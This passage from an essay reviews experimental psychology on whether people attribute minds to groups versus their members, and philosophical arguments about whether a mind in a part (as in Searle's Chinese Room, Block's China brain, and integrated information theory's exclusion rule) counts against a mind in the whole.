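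Waytz and Young averaged the ratings for each group and then compared the groups. The more mind people saw in a group, the less they saw in its average member (a correlation of −0.60). In the second study, 18 people rated 20 other groups, such as Burger King and the US Navy, and the correlation was −0.71. Waytz and Young call this pattern the group-member mind trade-off.

Both figures describe 20 averages, not individual people, so they don't show that somebody who rated the Navy's mind highly rated the sailors' minds lower as a result. Cohesion was also closely related to both ratings. Its correlation with group mind was 0.87 in the first study and 0.91 in the second, and its correlation with member mind was −0.78 and −0.74. Perhaps people think that a close-knit group acts as one and that its members all think alike. Cohesion would then raise the group's rating and lower the members' without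 either rating affecting the other.

The published figures allow a rough check. If *g* is group mind, *m* is member mind and *c* is cohesion, a standard formula estimates the correlation between *g* and *m* among groups that are equally cohesive:

(r_gm − r_gc × r_mc) / √((1 − r_gc²)(1 − r_mc²))

This gives about +0.25 instead of −0.60 for the first study, and about −0.13 instead of −0.71 for the second. With only 20 groups, we can't distinguish either result from zero. Cohesion could therefore account for the whole trade-off in these two studies. The check isn't conclusive, because people may have judged a group's cohesion partly by whether it seemed to have a mind. If they did, the formula removes some of what it is supposed to measure.

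### Tightly knit clubs and coordinated fish

Waytz and Young then manipulated cohesion. In the third study, 62 people read about 12 student clubs. Some read that the members of the drama club were all seniors from Ypsilanti, Michigan, lived in one house and had recently performed together. Others read that the members came from all over the world, were in different years, lived all around the city and had performed in separate casts. In the fourth study, 25 people watched two 44-second animations, one of identically sized fish swimming in coordination and the other of differently sized fish swimming without coordination.

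| Average rating (1 to 7) | Close-knit clubs | Loose clubs | Coordinated fish | Uncoordinated fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind of the group | 4.48 | 3.15 | 4.72 | 3.36 |
| Mind of the average member | 5.43 | 6.05 | 2.52 | 5.16 |
| Group's responsibility for what the group does | 5.16 | 3.89 | 5.28 | 3.36 |
| Member's responsibility for what the group does | 4.49 | 3.38 | 4.16 | 2.68 |
| Member's responsibility for his or her own actions | 5.87 | 6.04 | 2.80 | 5.44 |

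In both studies, greater cohesion raised ratings of the group's mind and lowered ratings of its members' minds. This is better evidence than the correlations because the same clubs appeared in close-knit and loose versions.

Waytz and Young suggest three explanations. Cohesion may affect the two ratings separately, as described above. People may have a finite amount of mind to attribute to any one social unit, which Waytz and Young call an "economy of mind". Or people may stop looking for minds once they find one that explains what the group does, because looking takes effort.

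The averages give little support to the idea of a fixed budget of mind. The two mind ratings add up to more for the close-knit clubs (9.91) than for the loose ones (9.20), but in the other study they add up to less for the coordinated fish (7.24) than for the uncoordinated ones (8.52). Rating points aren't units of mind, so these totals don't rule out a looser trade-off.

If people stop looking for minds once they find one, noticing a member's mind first could inhibit them from crediting the group with one. But Waytz and Young varied only cohesion, not which mind explained the group's behaviour. An experimenter could test this by describing the drama club as just as close-knit as before, but adding that its president makes every decision alone. If people then rated the club's mind lower, the drop would be much harder to attribute to cohesion.

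The fish are also a counterexample to the contrast claim. People rated the mind of the coordinated school at 4.72 and that of the average fish in it at only 2.52. But they attributed more mind to students than to even the closest club, perhaps because students resemble the observer more than fish do.

In the second study, the more mind raters saw in a group, the more responsible they held both the group and its average member for what the group did, with a correlation of 0.87 in each case. The result was the same for the clubs and fish. People therefore attribute less mind to a member of a close-knit group but hold that member more responsible for what the group does. So if something does pass from the members to the group, it doesn't include everything that usually goes with having a mind.

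It is also unclear whether the trade-off is a mistake. Waytz and Young cite research in which a group's actual abilities were either unrelated to its members' abilities or rose with them. In one study, groups remembered more when a particular member had a better memory. None of this research found that groups have more mind when their members have less.

### A creature among others of its kind

The wording of the first two studies raises a further doubt. Saying that a woman has a mind of her own usually means that she is independent, not that she is conscious, so people may have given marines a low rating because marines follow orders.

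In *Lost in the crowd*, Morewedge, Chandler and colleagues (2013) asked whether belonging to a group makes someone seem to have less mind in a fuller sense. They point out that the Boston Red Sox sharing the goal of crushing the Yankees doesn't imply that any player has less mental capacity. In their first three experiments, they showed people drawings of imaginary sea creatures and asked how far one creature appeared to have beliefs, desires, consciousness and intelligence.

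In the first experiment, 84 commuters at a Boston railway station saw a creature alone or with up to four identical ones. The more companions it had, the less mind they attributed to it, although the relationship was weak (−0.24). In the second, 157 commuters always saw five creatures. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the mind of one of them at 1.47 if the other four were of its own species and 1.91 if they were of another. The number of creatures was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. In the third, 95 people rated a creature's mind at 2.64 out of 5 when the others were its own colour and 3.03 when they were a different colour.

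A creature that looks different from its neighbours also stands out, and people may see more mind in whatever catches their attention. This could explain all three results even if people made no judgment about groups.

The fourth experiment has the same problem, but it gives a further clue about whether minds compete. In an online survey, 281 Americans saw five identical creatures in a tank. One of them, the target, was either close to the other four or on the far side of the tank. Participants rated the target's mind from 1 (as much mind as a rock) to 7 (as much mind as a human being).

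| Average rating (1 to 7) | Target far away | Target close |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 4.32 | 3.87 |
| The other four | 3.88 | 3.86 |

Being on its own raised the target's rating by nearly half a point without lowering the ratings of the other four. If participants had been dividing a fixed amount of mind among the five creatures, those four ratings should have fallen slightly. But participants didn't rate the group as a whole, so the experiment can't show whether the group's rating would have fallen as the target's rose.

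In the last experiment, 66 students looked at a photograph of three university support workers and rated how well 32 traits described them, from 0 to 100. For traits that people regard as central to human nature, such as being imaginative, curious or jealous, the average rating was 41.1 when the workers were in uniform and 47.8 when they wore their own clothes. A third set of students saw the workers in their own clothes but read a description of their usual uniform, and gave an average rating of 46.8, although the difference between this and the uniform rating fell just short of significance (p = 0.058).

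Morewedge and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on seeing people as a group rather than on knowing that they belong to one. If so, it might be weak for readers of the Chinese Room, who only read a description. But the people in the student club study also only read descriptions, and cohesion still affected their ratings. The two findings may be compatible. In a preliminary test, the description of the uniform didn't make the workers seem any more like a single group, whereas the much fuller descriptions of the clubs did change how cohesive the clubs seemed.

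### Companies that intend but don't feel

The studies described so far were mostly about mind in general. In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked which particular mental states people would ascribe to a group. They had people rate sentences about an invented company, Acme Corporation, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural").

Five of the sentences ascribed states such as believing, intending and wanting, and their averages ranged from 5.2 to 6.6, according to a table by Sytsma and Machery. The other five ascribed phenomenally conscious states, meaning states that feel like something to be in, and their averages ranged from 2.1 to 4.7. Scientific American reports that these five included claims that Acme was getting depressed and that it was experiencing great joy.

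A second comparison seemed even clearer. *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, Reuter's review of the field, gives an average rating of 6.1 for "Acme Corporation regrets its recent decision" and 2.8 for "Acme Corporation feels regret". Knobe and Prinz concluded that people are willing to ascribe intentions to companies but not feelings, and that judgments about feelings are especially sensitive to what a thing is physically made of.

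The ratings were not very stable. Knobe and Prinz thought that the sentence about Acme experiencing a sudden urge to advertise on the internet had scored surprisingly high, so they tested it again. It scored 2.9 with the word "experiencing" and 3.9 with "feeling", and they suspected that chance had inflated the original score.

The two sentences about regret also differ in more than one way, since only the first specifies what Acme regrets. Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, separated these differences by writing four versions of each sentence. McDonald's was either "upset" or "feeling upset", and the sentence either ended there or added "about the court's recent ruling". One set of people judged sentences about groups, and another judged matching sentences about individuals, with Donald in place of McDonald's.

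Including the word "feeling" made no significant difference, whether the sentence gave a reason (p = 0.534) or not (p = 0.203). Adding the reason made sentences about groups sound much more natural (p < 0.001) but had no significant effect on sentences about individuals (p = 0.891). Apparently people can imagine an individual such as Donald being upset without being told why, but want a reason when the sentence is about a group such as McDonald's.

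The original result holds up when researchers repeat Knobe and Prinz's method, as Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian did in 2010, but much of it disappears when the sentences match. That doesn't show that people ascribe feelings to companies as readily as intentions. Arico's sentences that were supposed not to mention feelings included "The battalion is in excruciating pain" and "Jamba Juice had great joy". Anyone would take pain and joy to be feelings even without the word "feeling", so the experiment mainly tested the effect of the word.

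Sytsma and Machery object to comparing groups with individuals because the two differ in organisation and behaviour as well as in what they are made of. People might deny that Acme is in pain, for example, because it can't wince or burst into tears.

### Students in Hong Kong

Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian wanted to weaken arguments that rely on the intuition that a nation or a company obviously can't have experiences. If people elsewhere don't share this intuition, it may have more to do with where philosophers grew up than with what minds are like.

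They gave similar sentences to people in the United States and Hong Kong, including one about the pop group Destiny's Child feeling insecure after a poor performance. In both places, people found it odder to ascribe feelings to groups than to individuals, but the difference was significantly smaller in Hong Kong.

In *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, the blogger Soyo_Kim (2025) reproduces parts of their article that suggest a reason. In 2005 Yoshihisa Kashima and colleagues studied how far people in different cultures regard individuals and groups as real, single things. When asked about having a fixed underlying nature, participants in every culture studied considered individuals more of a unit than groups. When asked about agency, the ability to act on one's own account, only Western participants did.

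This supports the idea that an observer's background affects how hard she finds it to see a whole as minded. But the Hong Kong participants were university students taking courses taught in English, so they may not be typical of people in Hong Kong. Arico also notes that they answered in English. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how natural an English sentence sounds to someone who grew up speaking another language.

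### Who is upset when McDonald's is upset

All these researchers asked whether a sentence sounds natural, not whether people think it is true of the company. "The committee is bored" sounds natural, but most speakers would mean that the people on the committee are bored. This is a distributive reading, which takes a statement about a group as a statement about its members. "The committee has nine members" can't be read this way, since no member has nine members.

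Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, used this distinction to argue against what they call the discontinuity view, that people ascribe thoughts but not feelings to things without the right kind of body. They asked people to replace the name of a group with a pronoun. Presumably, someone who replaces "McDonald's" with "it" is thinking of the company, and someone who chooses "they" is thinking of the people in it. Reuter reports that people chose the plural more often when the sentence ascribed a mental state, and equally often for feelings and intentions.

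Some of Arico's earlier sentences almost require a distributive reading. One was "The Giants felt proud after they won the Super Bowl", which contains the plural pronoun "they". Another described a battalion feeling excruciating pain from an attack, and readers would surely picture wounded soldiers rather than a single pain felt by the battalion as a whole.

Of all the evidence on transferred ascription, this comes closest to showing people ascribe the same state to a part instead of the whole. The sentence describes McDonald's as upset about a court ruling, and readers who can't see how a company could be upset about anything may ascribe that same state to its staff. In the Chinese Room, by contrast, readers who deny that the room understands Chinese don't conclude that the man does. In the studies of clubs and fish, people rated mind in general rather than a particular state.

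The transfer claim further requires that failing to credit the company with upset makes people credit the staff with *more* upset than they otherwise would. Phelan and colleagues recorded which pronoun people chose, but not how upset they thought anyone was. Readers may also have taken "McDonald's" to mean the staff from the start and never considered the company, much as the people outside Searle's room may assume straight away that a Chinese speaker is inside.

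The lack of a difference between feelings and intentions is also a problem for a transfer account. If people moved a state to the staff because they found it hard to ascribe to the company, they should have chosen "they" more often for joy than for planning. People may still find both equally hard to ascribe to a company. In that case, the high ratings for "Acme intends" would be evidence about Acme's managers and not about Acme.

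### Whether "they" is only a way of talking

English speakers often call a company "they" even in sentences that don't mention a mental state, as in "they've put their prices up". The plural might therefore be a habit of speech that isn't evidence of whether people ascribe a mental state to the group or to its members.

A general habit of this kind can't be the whole explanation, because it would make "they" equally common in sentences about prices and sentences about beliefs, and people chose it more often for mental states. A narrower habit could still explain the result. Verbs such as "think" and "worry" nearly always have people as their subjects, so a plural pronoun may sound better beside them, whatever the speaker believes about companies.

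Small changes of wording can direct attention to the whole or to the parts. *The paradox of group mind* proposes that "a group of people" may seem to have little mind, while "people in a group" may seem to have as much as an individual does. The two phrases can describe the same people in the same place, so a difference in ratings would have to come from whether the reader is thinking of the group or its members.

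Asking directly about the members is a better test than asking for a pronoun. If "the company is worried" always has a distributive reading, meaning only that its staff are worried, nobody should accept it while denying that they are. But in research published in 2014, Adrianna Jenkins and colleagues found that people were sometimes willing to ascribe a mental state to a group while denying it to every one of its members. People must therefore sometimes mean the group itself.

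Jenkins and colleagues also scanned people's brains as they read about the mental states of groups and individuals or predicted what a group or individual would do. Activity in two regions involved in thinking about minds, the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporo-parietal junction, didn't differ between thinking about groups and thinking about individuals.

The scans are weaker evidence against the distributive reading than the questionnaire is. If people think about a company's mind by thinking about its staff, the same regions should be active, because staff are individuals. The scans do suggest that mental words about groups aren't empty figures of speech, though similar levels of activity don't prove that people think about groups and individuals in the same way.

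People therefore seem able to use both readings, and nobody has established why they choose one over the other. On a transfer account, the harder it is to see a group as a single thing, the more readily people should give its mental states to its members. An experimenter could test this by describing either the close-knit or the loose version of the drama club, saying that the club was upset about losing a competition, and asking how upset the club was and how upset each member was. If people rated the loose club as less upset than the close-knit one but its members as more upset, the result would fit the transfer account. The descriptions would have to give the members of both clubs equal reason to be upset, since people might expect friends who live together to take a defeat harder.

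### What makes a collection one thing

People won't credit a collection of things with a mind unless they first see it as a whole. Some philosophers, called universalists, hold that any collection of things makes up a further thing. The philosopher Eli Hirsch replied that it would be crazy to say, in plain English, that there is something made up of his nose and the Eiffel Tower.

Psychologists who study groups have mostly followed Donald Campbell, who argued in 1958 that a collection seems like a unit when its members are similar, are close together and share a common fate. Waytz and Young built their descriptions of the clubs from these three features. But the features don't suit machines very well. A clock is much more obviously one thing than the pebbles on a beach are, even though its parts are less alike.

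The philosophers David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer found a different pattern. When asked whether various things made up a further thing, people tended to say yes if the result served a purpose. This explains the clock, and also why Hirsch's example sounds crazy, since a nose and the Eiffel Tower serve no purpose together.

By Campbell's features, the Chinese Room hardly counts as a unit. The man, the book and the scratch paper are close together, but they aren't similar, and they needn't share a fate, since the man could walk out if the paper burned. On Rose and Schaffer's account the room is one thing, because everything in it serves to answer questions in Chinese. A toaster is also one thing in this sense, because its parts serve a purpose. Readers may therefore accept that the room is a single object without seeing it as the kind of unit that, like a close-knit club, could have a mind of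 its own.

The experiments on groups apply only partly to the room. A club has many members with minds, all about equally suitable for credit, whereas the room has one person among lifeless things. He resembles the sea creature surrounded by another species, which people credited with more mind than a creature among its own kind. If standing out has that effect among five sea creatures, it might well have a larger effect for a man surrounded by paper. But Morewedge and colleagues never tested a creature among objects, and nobody doubts that the man has a mind.

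Searle's gymnasium full of English speakers is closer to the groups in these studies, because its occupants are alike, are in one place and work at the same task. The results for clubs and fish therefore suggest that people would more easily see a mind in the gymnasium if the workers moved in step than if they wandered about. People might also see less of a mind in each worker. Even so, the distributive reading can't identify anyone who understands the Chinese, because none of the workers knows the language.

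## Whether a mind in a part counts against a mind in the whole

A reader who thinks the man in the Chinese Room has a mind and the room does not may be right. Experiments can't settle this, because they only record where people think the mind is. But we can check the reader's reasoning. If something about the man is a good reason to deny that the room has a mind, she is justified in crediting him instead of the room. Otherwise, she needs a reason to deny the room a mind that would apply just as well without him.

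### From the man's ignorance to the room's

The simplest argument against the room has two premises:

1. The man doesn't understand Chinese.
2. The man is part of the system that answers the questions.
3. So the system doesn't understand Chinese.

The philosopher Jack Copeland objected in 1993 that the conclusion doesn't follow. *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (2009) describes his treatment of the argument's logic as the only detailed one its author knew of. Ned Block makes the same point by noting that even if Bill has never sold uranium to North Korea, it doesn't follow that Bill's company never has. The example appears in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply*, a dialogue reconstructed from Block's and Searle's writings.

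Copeland thinks the mistake is even more obvious in Searle's gymnasium, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. None of the people there understands Chinese, but that leaves open whether the simulation they carry out together does.

Some properties carry over from parts to wholes. If every thread in a jumper is wool, the jumper is wool. Searle could rescue the argument by showing that understanding works the same way, but an example of David Cole's suggests that it doesn't. Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew exactly what it was doing as it squirted neurotransmitter at its neighbours. The neurons would find it implausible that this activity produced somebody who understood English, since none of them did. But Cole would understand English even if his neurons thought only in Chinese.

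The man in the room is in the same position as one of those neurons, so we shouldn't give much weight to his opinion of the system. That doesn't show that the room understands anything, because nobody knows in advance that it understands Chinese, whereas Cole already knew that he understood English.

### When the system is inside the man

Searle's reply was to have the man memorise everything and work outdoors. The argument then becomes:

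1. The man still doesn't understand Chinese.
2. Everything in the system is now in him.
3. So the system doesn't understand Chinese.

Searle describes the system in this version as "just a part of him", so he is now reasoning from the whole to a part. That isn't valid either, since a woman's heart may weigh 300 grams even though she doesn't. The argument also needs the premise that if any part of the man understood Chinese, he would too.

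Copeland rejects that premise. He says that modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though most cricketers couldn't solve those equations on paper. In the same way, something inside Searle's head might understand Chinese even though Searle didn't.

The premise seems more plausible for conscious states, because we would expect a man to notice if part of him were in agony. But that expectation assumes that he shares one consciousness with the part, and those who think the room understands Chinese deny that he does in this case. David Chalmers thinks that the man who has memorised the rules would contain "two mental systems realized within the same physical space". If Chalmers is right, the man would be unaware of any understanding of Chinese in the other system.

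A comparison in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Searle a better argument. In 1998 Andy Clark and Chalmers discussed a man with a failing memory who regains his abilities by writing things down in a notebook. If moving information out of a head can preserve an ability, moving it in should preserve one too. So if the room had understood Chinese, a man who absorbed the room should have gained its understanding, but he didn't.

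This gives us some reason to accept the missing premise. But by memorising the rules, the man does gain the ability to answer questions in Chinese without a book. People who think the room understood Chinese can say that the understanding moved into his head with the rules and belongs to a second system there. The comparison with the notebook doesn't rule that out.

Searle also complains that the systems reply begs the question. The only reason to suppose that a subsystem understands Chinese, he says, is that it gives the right answers, and he designed the thought experiment to test whether right answers are enough. In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, Shaffer agrees that the familiar versions of the reply beg the question. But he thinks the reply succeeds in a more modest version that claims only that understanding *could* emerge from complex symbol manipulation.

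The modest version is enough to block Searle's argument. He set out to prove that running a program is never sufficient for understanding, so his critics need to find only one gap in the proof. Showing that the room does understand Chinese would take a further argument, which Copeland's objection doesn't provide.

### A rule against minds within minds

The man's mind, rather than his ignorance, is the basis of another argument:

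1. Nothing that has a mind has a part that also has one.
2. The man has a mind and is part of the room.
3. So the room has no mind.

This argument is valid, so the question is whether its first premise, an anti-nesting principle, is true. If it is, people who credit the room with less of a mind after noticing the man are reasoning correctly, and the inhibition effect isn't a bias.

Hilary Putnam proposed a rule of this kind in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967). He argued that pain is a functional state, meaning that a creature is in pain because of how its inner states connect with one another, with its senses and with its behaviour. He represented these connections as a table that gives the probability of each action and each next state for every combination of inner state and sensory input.

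Putnam held that a creature can feel pain only if it has the right kind of machine table, which he thought would probably require something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that signal damage. He added that a creature that feels pain can't be divided into parts that each have a table of that kind.

He explained in one sentence that he added the rule to keep swarms of bees from counting as single feelers of pain, but he gave no argument that a swarm can't feel pain. If we accept the rule only because it gives the answer we wanted about swarms, we can't then use it as evidence about rooms.

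### The nation of China

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block imagines a system whose working parts are people. He introduces the idea of a machine table with the example of a drinks machine that sells a Coke for ten cents.

| Coin | Machine in state 1 | Machine in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | Gives nothing, goes to state 2 | Gives a Coke, goes to state 1 |
| Dime (10 cents) | Gives a Coke, stays in state 1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to state 1 |

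The table lists what the states do and omits what they are made of. We could call state 1 "wanting a dime" and state 2 "wanting a nickel". Nobody thinks a drinks machine wants anything, but proponents of the simplest form of functionalism make the same sort of claim about a person, whose table would be far bigger.

Block's homunculi-head has an artificial body that looks like yours, and each of the little men in its hollow head carries out one square of your machine table. One man's only task is to press button 191 and change the card on the wall to M when the card reads G and the light for input 17 comes on. He needn't know that he is helping to run a body.

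In the larger version, the government of China agrees to realise a human mind for an hour. A billion citizens replace the little men, connected by two-way radio to one another and to the artificial body, and satellites display the current letter for everyone to see. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the citizens telephone one another in the pattern of firing neurons.

Block's argument against functionalism runs as follows:

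1. If functionalism is true, having a particular conscious experience is the same thing as being in a particular state of the table.
2. The nation and its artificial body can be in that state.
3. It is doubtful that there is anything it is like to be the nation and its body.
4. So it is doubtful that functionalism is true.

Critics of the second premise might say that an hour is too short, or that a billion people with radios would be too slow. Block replies that a table describes what a system *would* do with each input, and such a description can be true of a system that exists for only a moment. He answers the objection about speed by noting that we might one day meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography.

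The size of the population is a bigger problem. According to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), Paul and Patricia Churchland calculated that an adequate model of a mind would take at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ homunculi, while China has about 10⁹ people. Block could answer, as he does about speed, that the system only has to be possible in principle, but readers' doubts would then be about a crowd that none of them can picture.

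The third premise rests on intuition, and Block admits that intuitions about minds are open to doubt. A lump of grey tissue seems no more likely to have experiences than a group of little men. But he points out that we can overrule the intuition about brains because we have brains and know that we have experiences, whereas we have no such knowledge about the nation. The body's screams and winces aren't good evidence of experience either, because we can explain them by somebody having designed the body to imitate us.

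The three premises don't include the claim that the citizens have minds, so Block's argument would work just as well with a billion radio-controlled switches. Another thought experiment leads Block to reject the explanation that the nation of China lacks a mind because it already has too much mentality inside it, although the example is easy to read that way.

### People smaller than electrons

Suppose that matter in some distant region is infinitely divisible, and that intelligent people much smaller than our elementary particles live there. They discover our kind of matter and decide to copy it by building spaceships the size of electrons and protons. A crew of experts flies each ship so that it behaves exactly like the real particle. They soon make large quantities of imitation oxygen and carbon.

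You arrive, suspect nothing, and set up a colony. You breathe the air and eat what you grow, so after a few years your body consists mostly of tiny spaceships.

Block thinks you could still think and feel pain. The chemistry of your synapses is the same as before, and as far as anyone knows, a change that leaves that chemistry unchanged doesn't affect the mind. But you now depend, at every moment, on the work of an enormous number of people with minds of their own.

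The story is a counterexample to the most plausible version of Putnam's rule. Block considers three readings of the rule, and the table also applies each one to the Chinese Room. "Allowed" means only that the rule doesn't prevent the thing from having a mind.

| Reading of the rule | Pregnant woman | Nation of China | Colonist | Chinese Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parts can't all have minds | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
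| No part can have a mind | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| No part with a mind can be crucial to how the whole works | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The first reading would exclude a swarm of bees, if every bee has a mind. But it doesn't exclude the nation of China or the Chinese Room, because neither the artificial body nor the rulebook has a mind. The second would imply that pregnant women don't feel pain. The third is right about pregnant women but wrong about the colonist.

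The rule also gives the wrong result for Haugeland's patient, whose neurons depend on a demon. It implies that she has no mind if the demon has one, although Searle and Haugeland both say that she does have a mind. And the rule would exclude the Chinese Room only while a man was working in it. If a rack of relays replaced him, the rule would no longer exclude the room, even though the room's answers would be the same.

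A defender of the rule could try a fourth reading, on which a part's mind counts against the whole only if the part does its job by thinking at the level where the whole is supposed to think. This would separate the two cases, because the man reads and follows rules, whereas the crews merely keep the colonist's chemistry going. But the defender would have to explain why thinking at that level rules out a second mind, and it is hard to see how to do so without assuming that the room has none.

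On Block's own explanation, we doubt that the nation of China has a mind partly because we reasonably think that our mental states depend on our having the psychology and nervous system we have. The nation may lack both, though the colonist still has them. This explanation doesn't depend on nesting, since we would have the same reason for doubt if a billion switches replaced the people.

### The exclusion rule and the fading citizen

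The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory contains an anti-nesting principle with more theory behind it. The theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, which is roughly how much a system's parts constrain one another as a whole beyond what they would do separately. Many overlapping systems have some integrated information, including half a brain, and a whole brain together with the telephone its owner is talking into. Under the theory's exclusion rule, only the one with the most integrated information among those that overlap is conscious.

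Unlike Putnam, Tononi gives an argument for the rule, and he didn't introduce it to exclude swarms of bees. He starts from the observation that an experience has definite borders, in that it contains certain things and nothing else, and infers that the physical system behind it must have definite borders too. Someone may doubt that inference.

The rule can also exclude either the part or the whole from being conscious. A citizen's brain is normally far more integrated than her country, so she is conscious and the country isn't. If the country became more integrated than her brain, it would be conscious instead of her.

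In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that materialists have no good grounds for denying that something is conscious merely because its parts are conscious or spread out. One of his examples is an alien species that looks like a woolly mammoth and behaves much as we do, but has millions of insects in its head instead of neurons. If we met these aliens and got to know them, he thinks, we would hardly stop considering them conscious when we learned about the insects.

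The exclusion rule makes a person's consciousness depend on what is going on around her. If engineers connected the citizens of a country more and more tightly, one additional link could eventually make the country conscious instead of its citizens. Every citizen would stop being conscious at once. Yet the last link might hardly change what goes on in each brain, so they would presumably go on chatting and complaining of headaches. A supporter of the theory can accept this result, but it is hard to believe, and a critic may well prefer to say that the citizens stay conscious whatever happens to the country.

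The rule is also less useful against the Chinese Room than it first seems. The man's brain is surely more integrated than the man together with his papers, so the rule would credit the mind to him. But supporters of the theory think that conventional computers have very little integrated information, whatever program they run, so they would deny the room a mind even if relays replaced the man.

### Crediting the brain with what the person does

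Max Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher, worry about the opposite mistake. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they complain that scientists habitually write that the brain thinks, believes, decides or interprets. In their view, only the person does these things. They call attributing them to the brain the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

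Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. It makes sense to ascribe a mental state to something only if its behaviour could count as a sign of that state.
2. People and other animals behave in such ways, but brains don't.
3. So it makes no sense to say that a brain thinks.

Bennett and Hacker take the first premise from Wittgenstein, who held that we can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees, hears or is conscious. They conclude that the sentence "Brains think" has no clear meaning, which is a stronger claim than that brains have been found not to think. They consider the sentence confused in much the same way as asking whether an aeroplane's engine is a good flier.

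Daniel Dennett replied in a debate with them, published in 2007 as *Neuroscience and Philosophy*. He agrees that we shouldn't credit a part of a brain with fully fledged belief. He had already distinguished explanations of persons from explanations of their parts in the 1960s. But he thinks we can credit the parts with simpler versions of the same states. A small child sort of believes her father is a doctor, although she has only a vague idea of what a doctor is. Part of a brain, or a robot, can sort of believe there is an open door ahead. Dennett thinks these descriptions are justified if they help us explain how a person does what she does, and that each part should do something simpler than the whole it belongs to.

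Neither side can easily prove the other wrong, because they disagree about how an ordinary word like "believe" can be used. In Dennett's favour, scientists do seem to learn something when they describe part of the visual system as guessing where an edge is, and they can say what would count as a wrong guess. Bennett and Hacker can fairly reply that the scientists have given "guess" a new, technical meaning. But a critic would then have to show that a given scientist had slipped back into the old meaning, not just object to the word.

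If Bennett and Hacker are right, no module in a cricketer's brain solves equations, and Copeland needs an example other than the cricket ball of a part doing something that the whole person can't. Block's example of Bill's company still works, because both Bill and companies really do sell things.

The man in the Chinese Room is a whole person, so saying that he understands English doesn't commit the mereological fallacy. In the version where he sits inside a robot, saying that he sees what is in front of the robot would commit it. If Dennett is right, a part can have a simple version of a mental state while the whole has a richer one, so crediting one is no reason to withhold credit from the other. Bennett and Hacker would deny the room a mind because it doesn't behave like a living creature, and the man's presence inside it gives them no further reason.

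### Finding out what lights the bulb

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, offer a more practical way to decide what belongs to a part and what belongs to a whole. They treat intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, as a fragile glass tends to break when someone strikes it. They hold that we have found the right owner of a disposition when three conditions are met:

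1. No smaller system inside it has the disposition.
2. The system as a whole has it.
3. We can change the system so that it no longer responds, but left unchanged it does respond in some conditions.

Their example is a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket. Connected properly, the three will light any working bulb. The battery alone produces current but can't get it to a bulb. The wire can carry current and the socket can pass it on to a bulb, but on its own neither has a source of current. No pair can light a bulb either, because each lacks a part it needs. Only the complete circuit is disposed to light bulbs, so the first two conditions hold.

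To explain the third condition, suppose somebody adds a second wire that short-circuits the first whenever we screw in a bulb. Philosophers call something that interferes in this way a fink. The original circuit is still able to light bulbs, but the fink stops it from doing so. Because the fink was added to the circuit, we can say what the circuit would have done without it.

A battery alone never lights a bulb, and nothing has been added to stop it. If it were still disposed to light bulbs, it would have to be its own fink, having the disposition and preventing it at the same time. Barack and Jaegle argue that this is impossible, since a thing with a disposition would respond in some circumstances as it actually is. When a proposed owner of a disposition turns out to be its own fink, either it lacks the disposition or we have drawn its borders in the wrong place.

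We can apply the test to the Chinese Room and the disposition to give sensible Chinese answers to Chinese questions. The man alone has nothing to look the questions up in, and the rulebook alone produces no answers. Without the scratch paper and the stocks of symbols, the man and the book can't produce an answer either, at least if the rules are too long for him to work through in his head. With them, they can. A prankster who shuffled the pages whenever a question arrived would be a fink, but he would be an addition to the room. All three conditions hold, so the disposition belongs to the room.

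Searle needn't object, because he never denied that the room gives good answers. The test locates a disposition to perform a task, and he doesn't think understanding is such a disposition. It shows where the performance comes from, but only someone who identifies understanding with the right performance can conclude from this exactly what understands.

The test gives a stranger result for the man who has memorised the rules. He could still answer the questions if he forgot his childhood and his taste in food, so something smaller than the whole man has the disposition to answer them. By the first condition, the whole man isn't the proper owner of that disposition. This seems to support the view that he contains a separate Chinese subsystem. But he memorised the rules in English, so the smaller system has to include whatever English he needs to follow them. That fits Searle's claim that the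 Chinese subsystem is only a part of the English one.

The first condition is itself an anti-nesting principle, but for dispositions rather than minds. Every citizen of Block's China has the disposition "to hold a conversation", so the nation can't be its proper owner, and neither can a colonist made of tiny crews. But no citizen has the disposition to answer exactly as you would, while the nation may have it. Barack and Jaegle prefer dispositions for particular tasks, which reduces the problem, but the result of applying the rule then depends on how finely we describe the task.

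It also depends on what we count as a part. Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, because the same agent does well in some settings and badly in others. But salt dissolves only in a suitable liquid, and we still call the salt soluble, not the salt and the water. Their own circuit can't light anything without a bulb, yet they don't count the bulb as part of it. Similarly, we could treat the rulebook as one of the circumstances in which the *man* is disposed to answer questions. We can't use the test to choose between these descriptions, so it isn't enough by itself to refute someone who has already decided to credit the man.

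### Adding up the parts

Another mistake is to find signs of a mind in different parts of a system and credit them all to the whole. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, warns against doing this with AI systems.

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues have drawn up lists of indicators of consciousness from the main scientific theories so that researchers can check AI systems for them. Khadangi regards this as an advance, but points out that "an AI" is often a collection of separate processes. It might contain a planning loop, a shared scratchpad, a module that monitors attention, a database of memories and a component that estimates confidence. Each may satisfy a different indicator, although the user sees only one name and one column of text.

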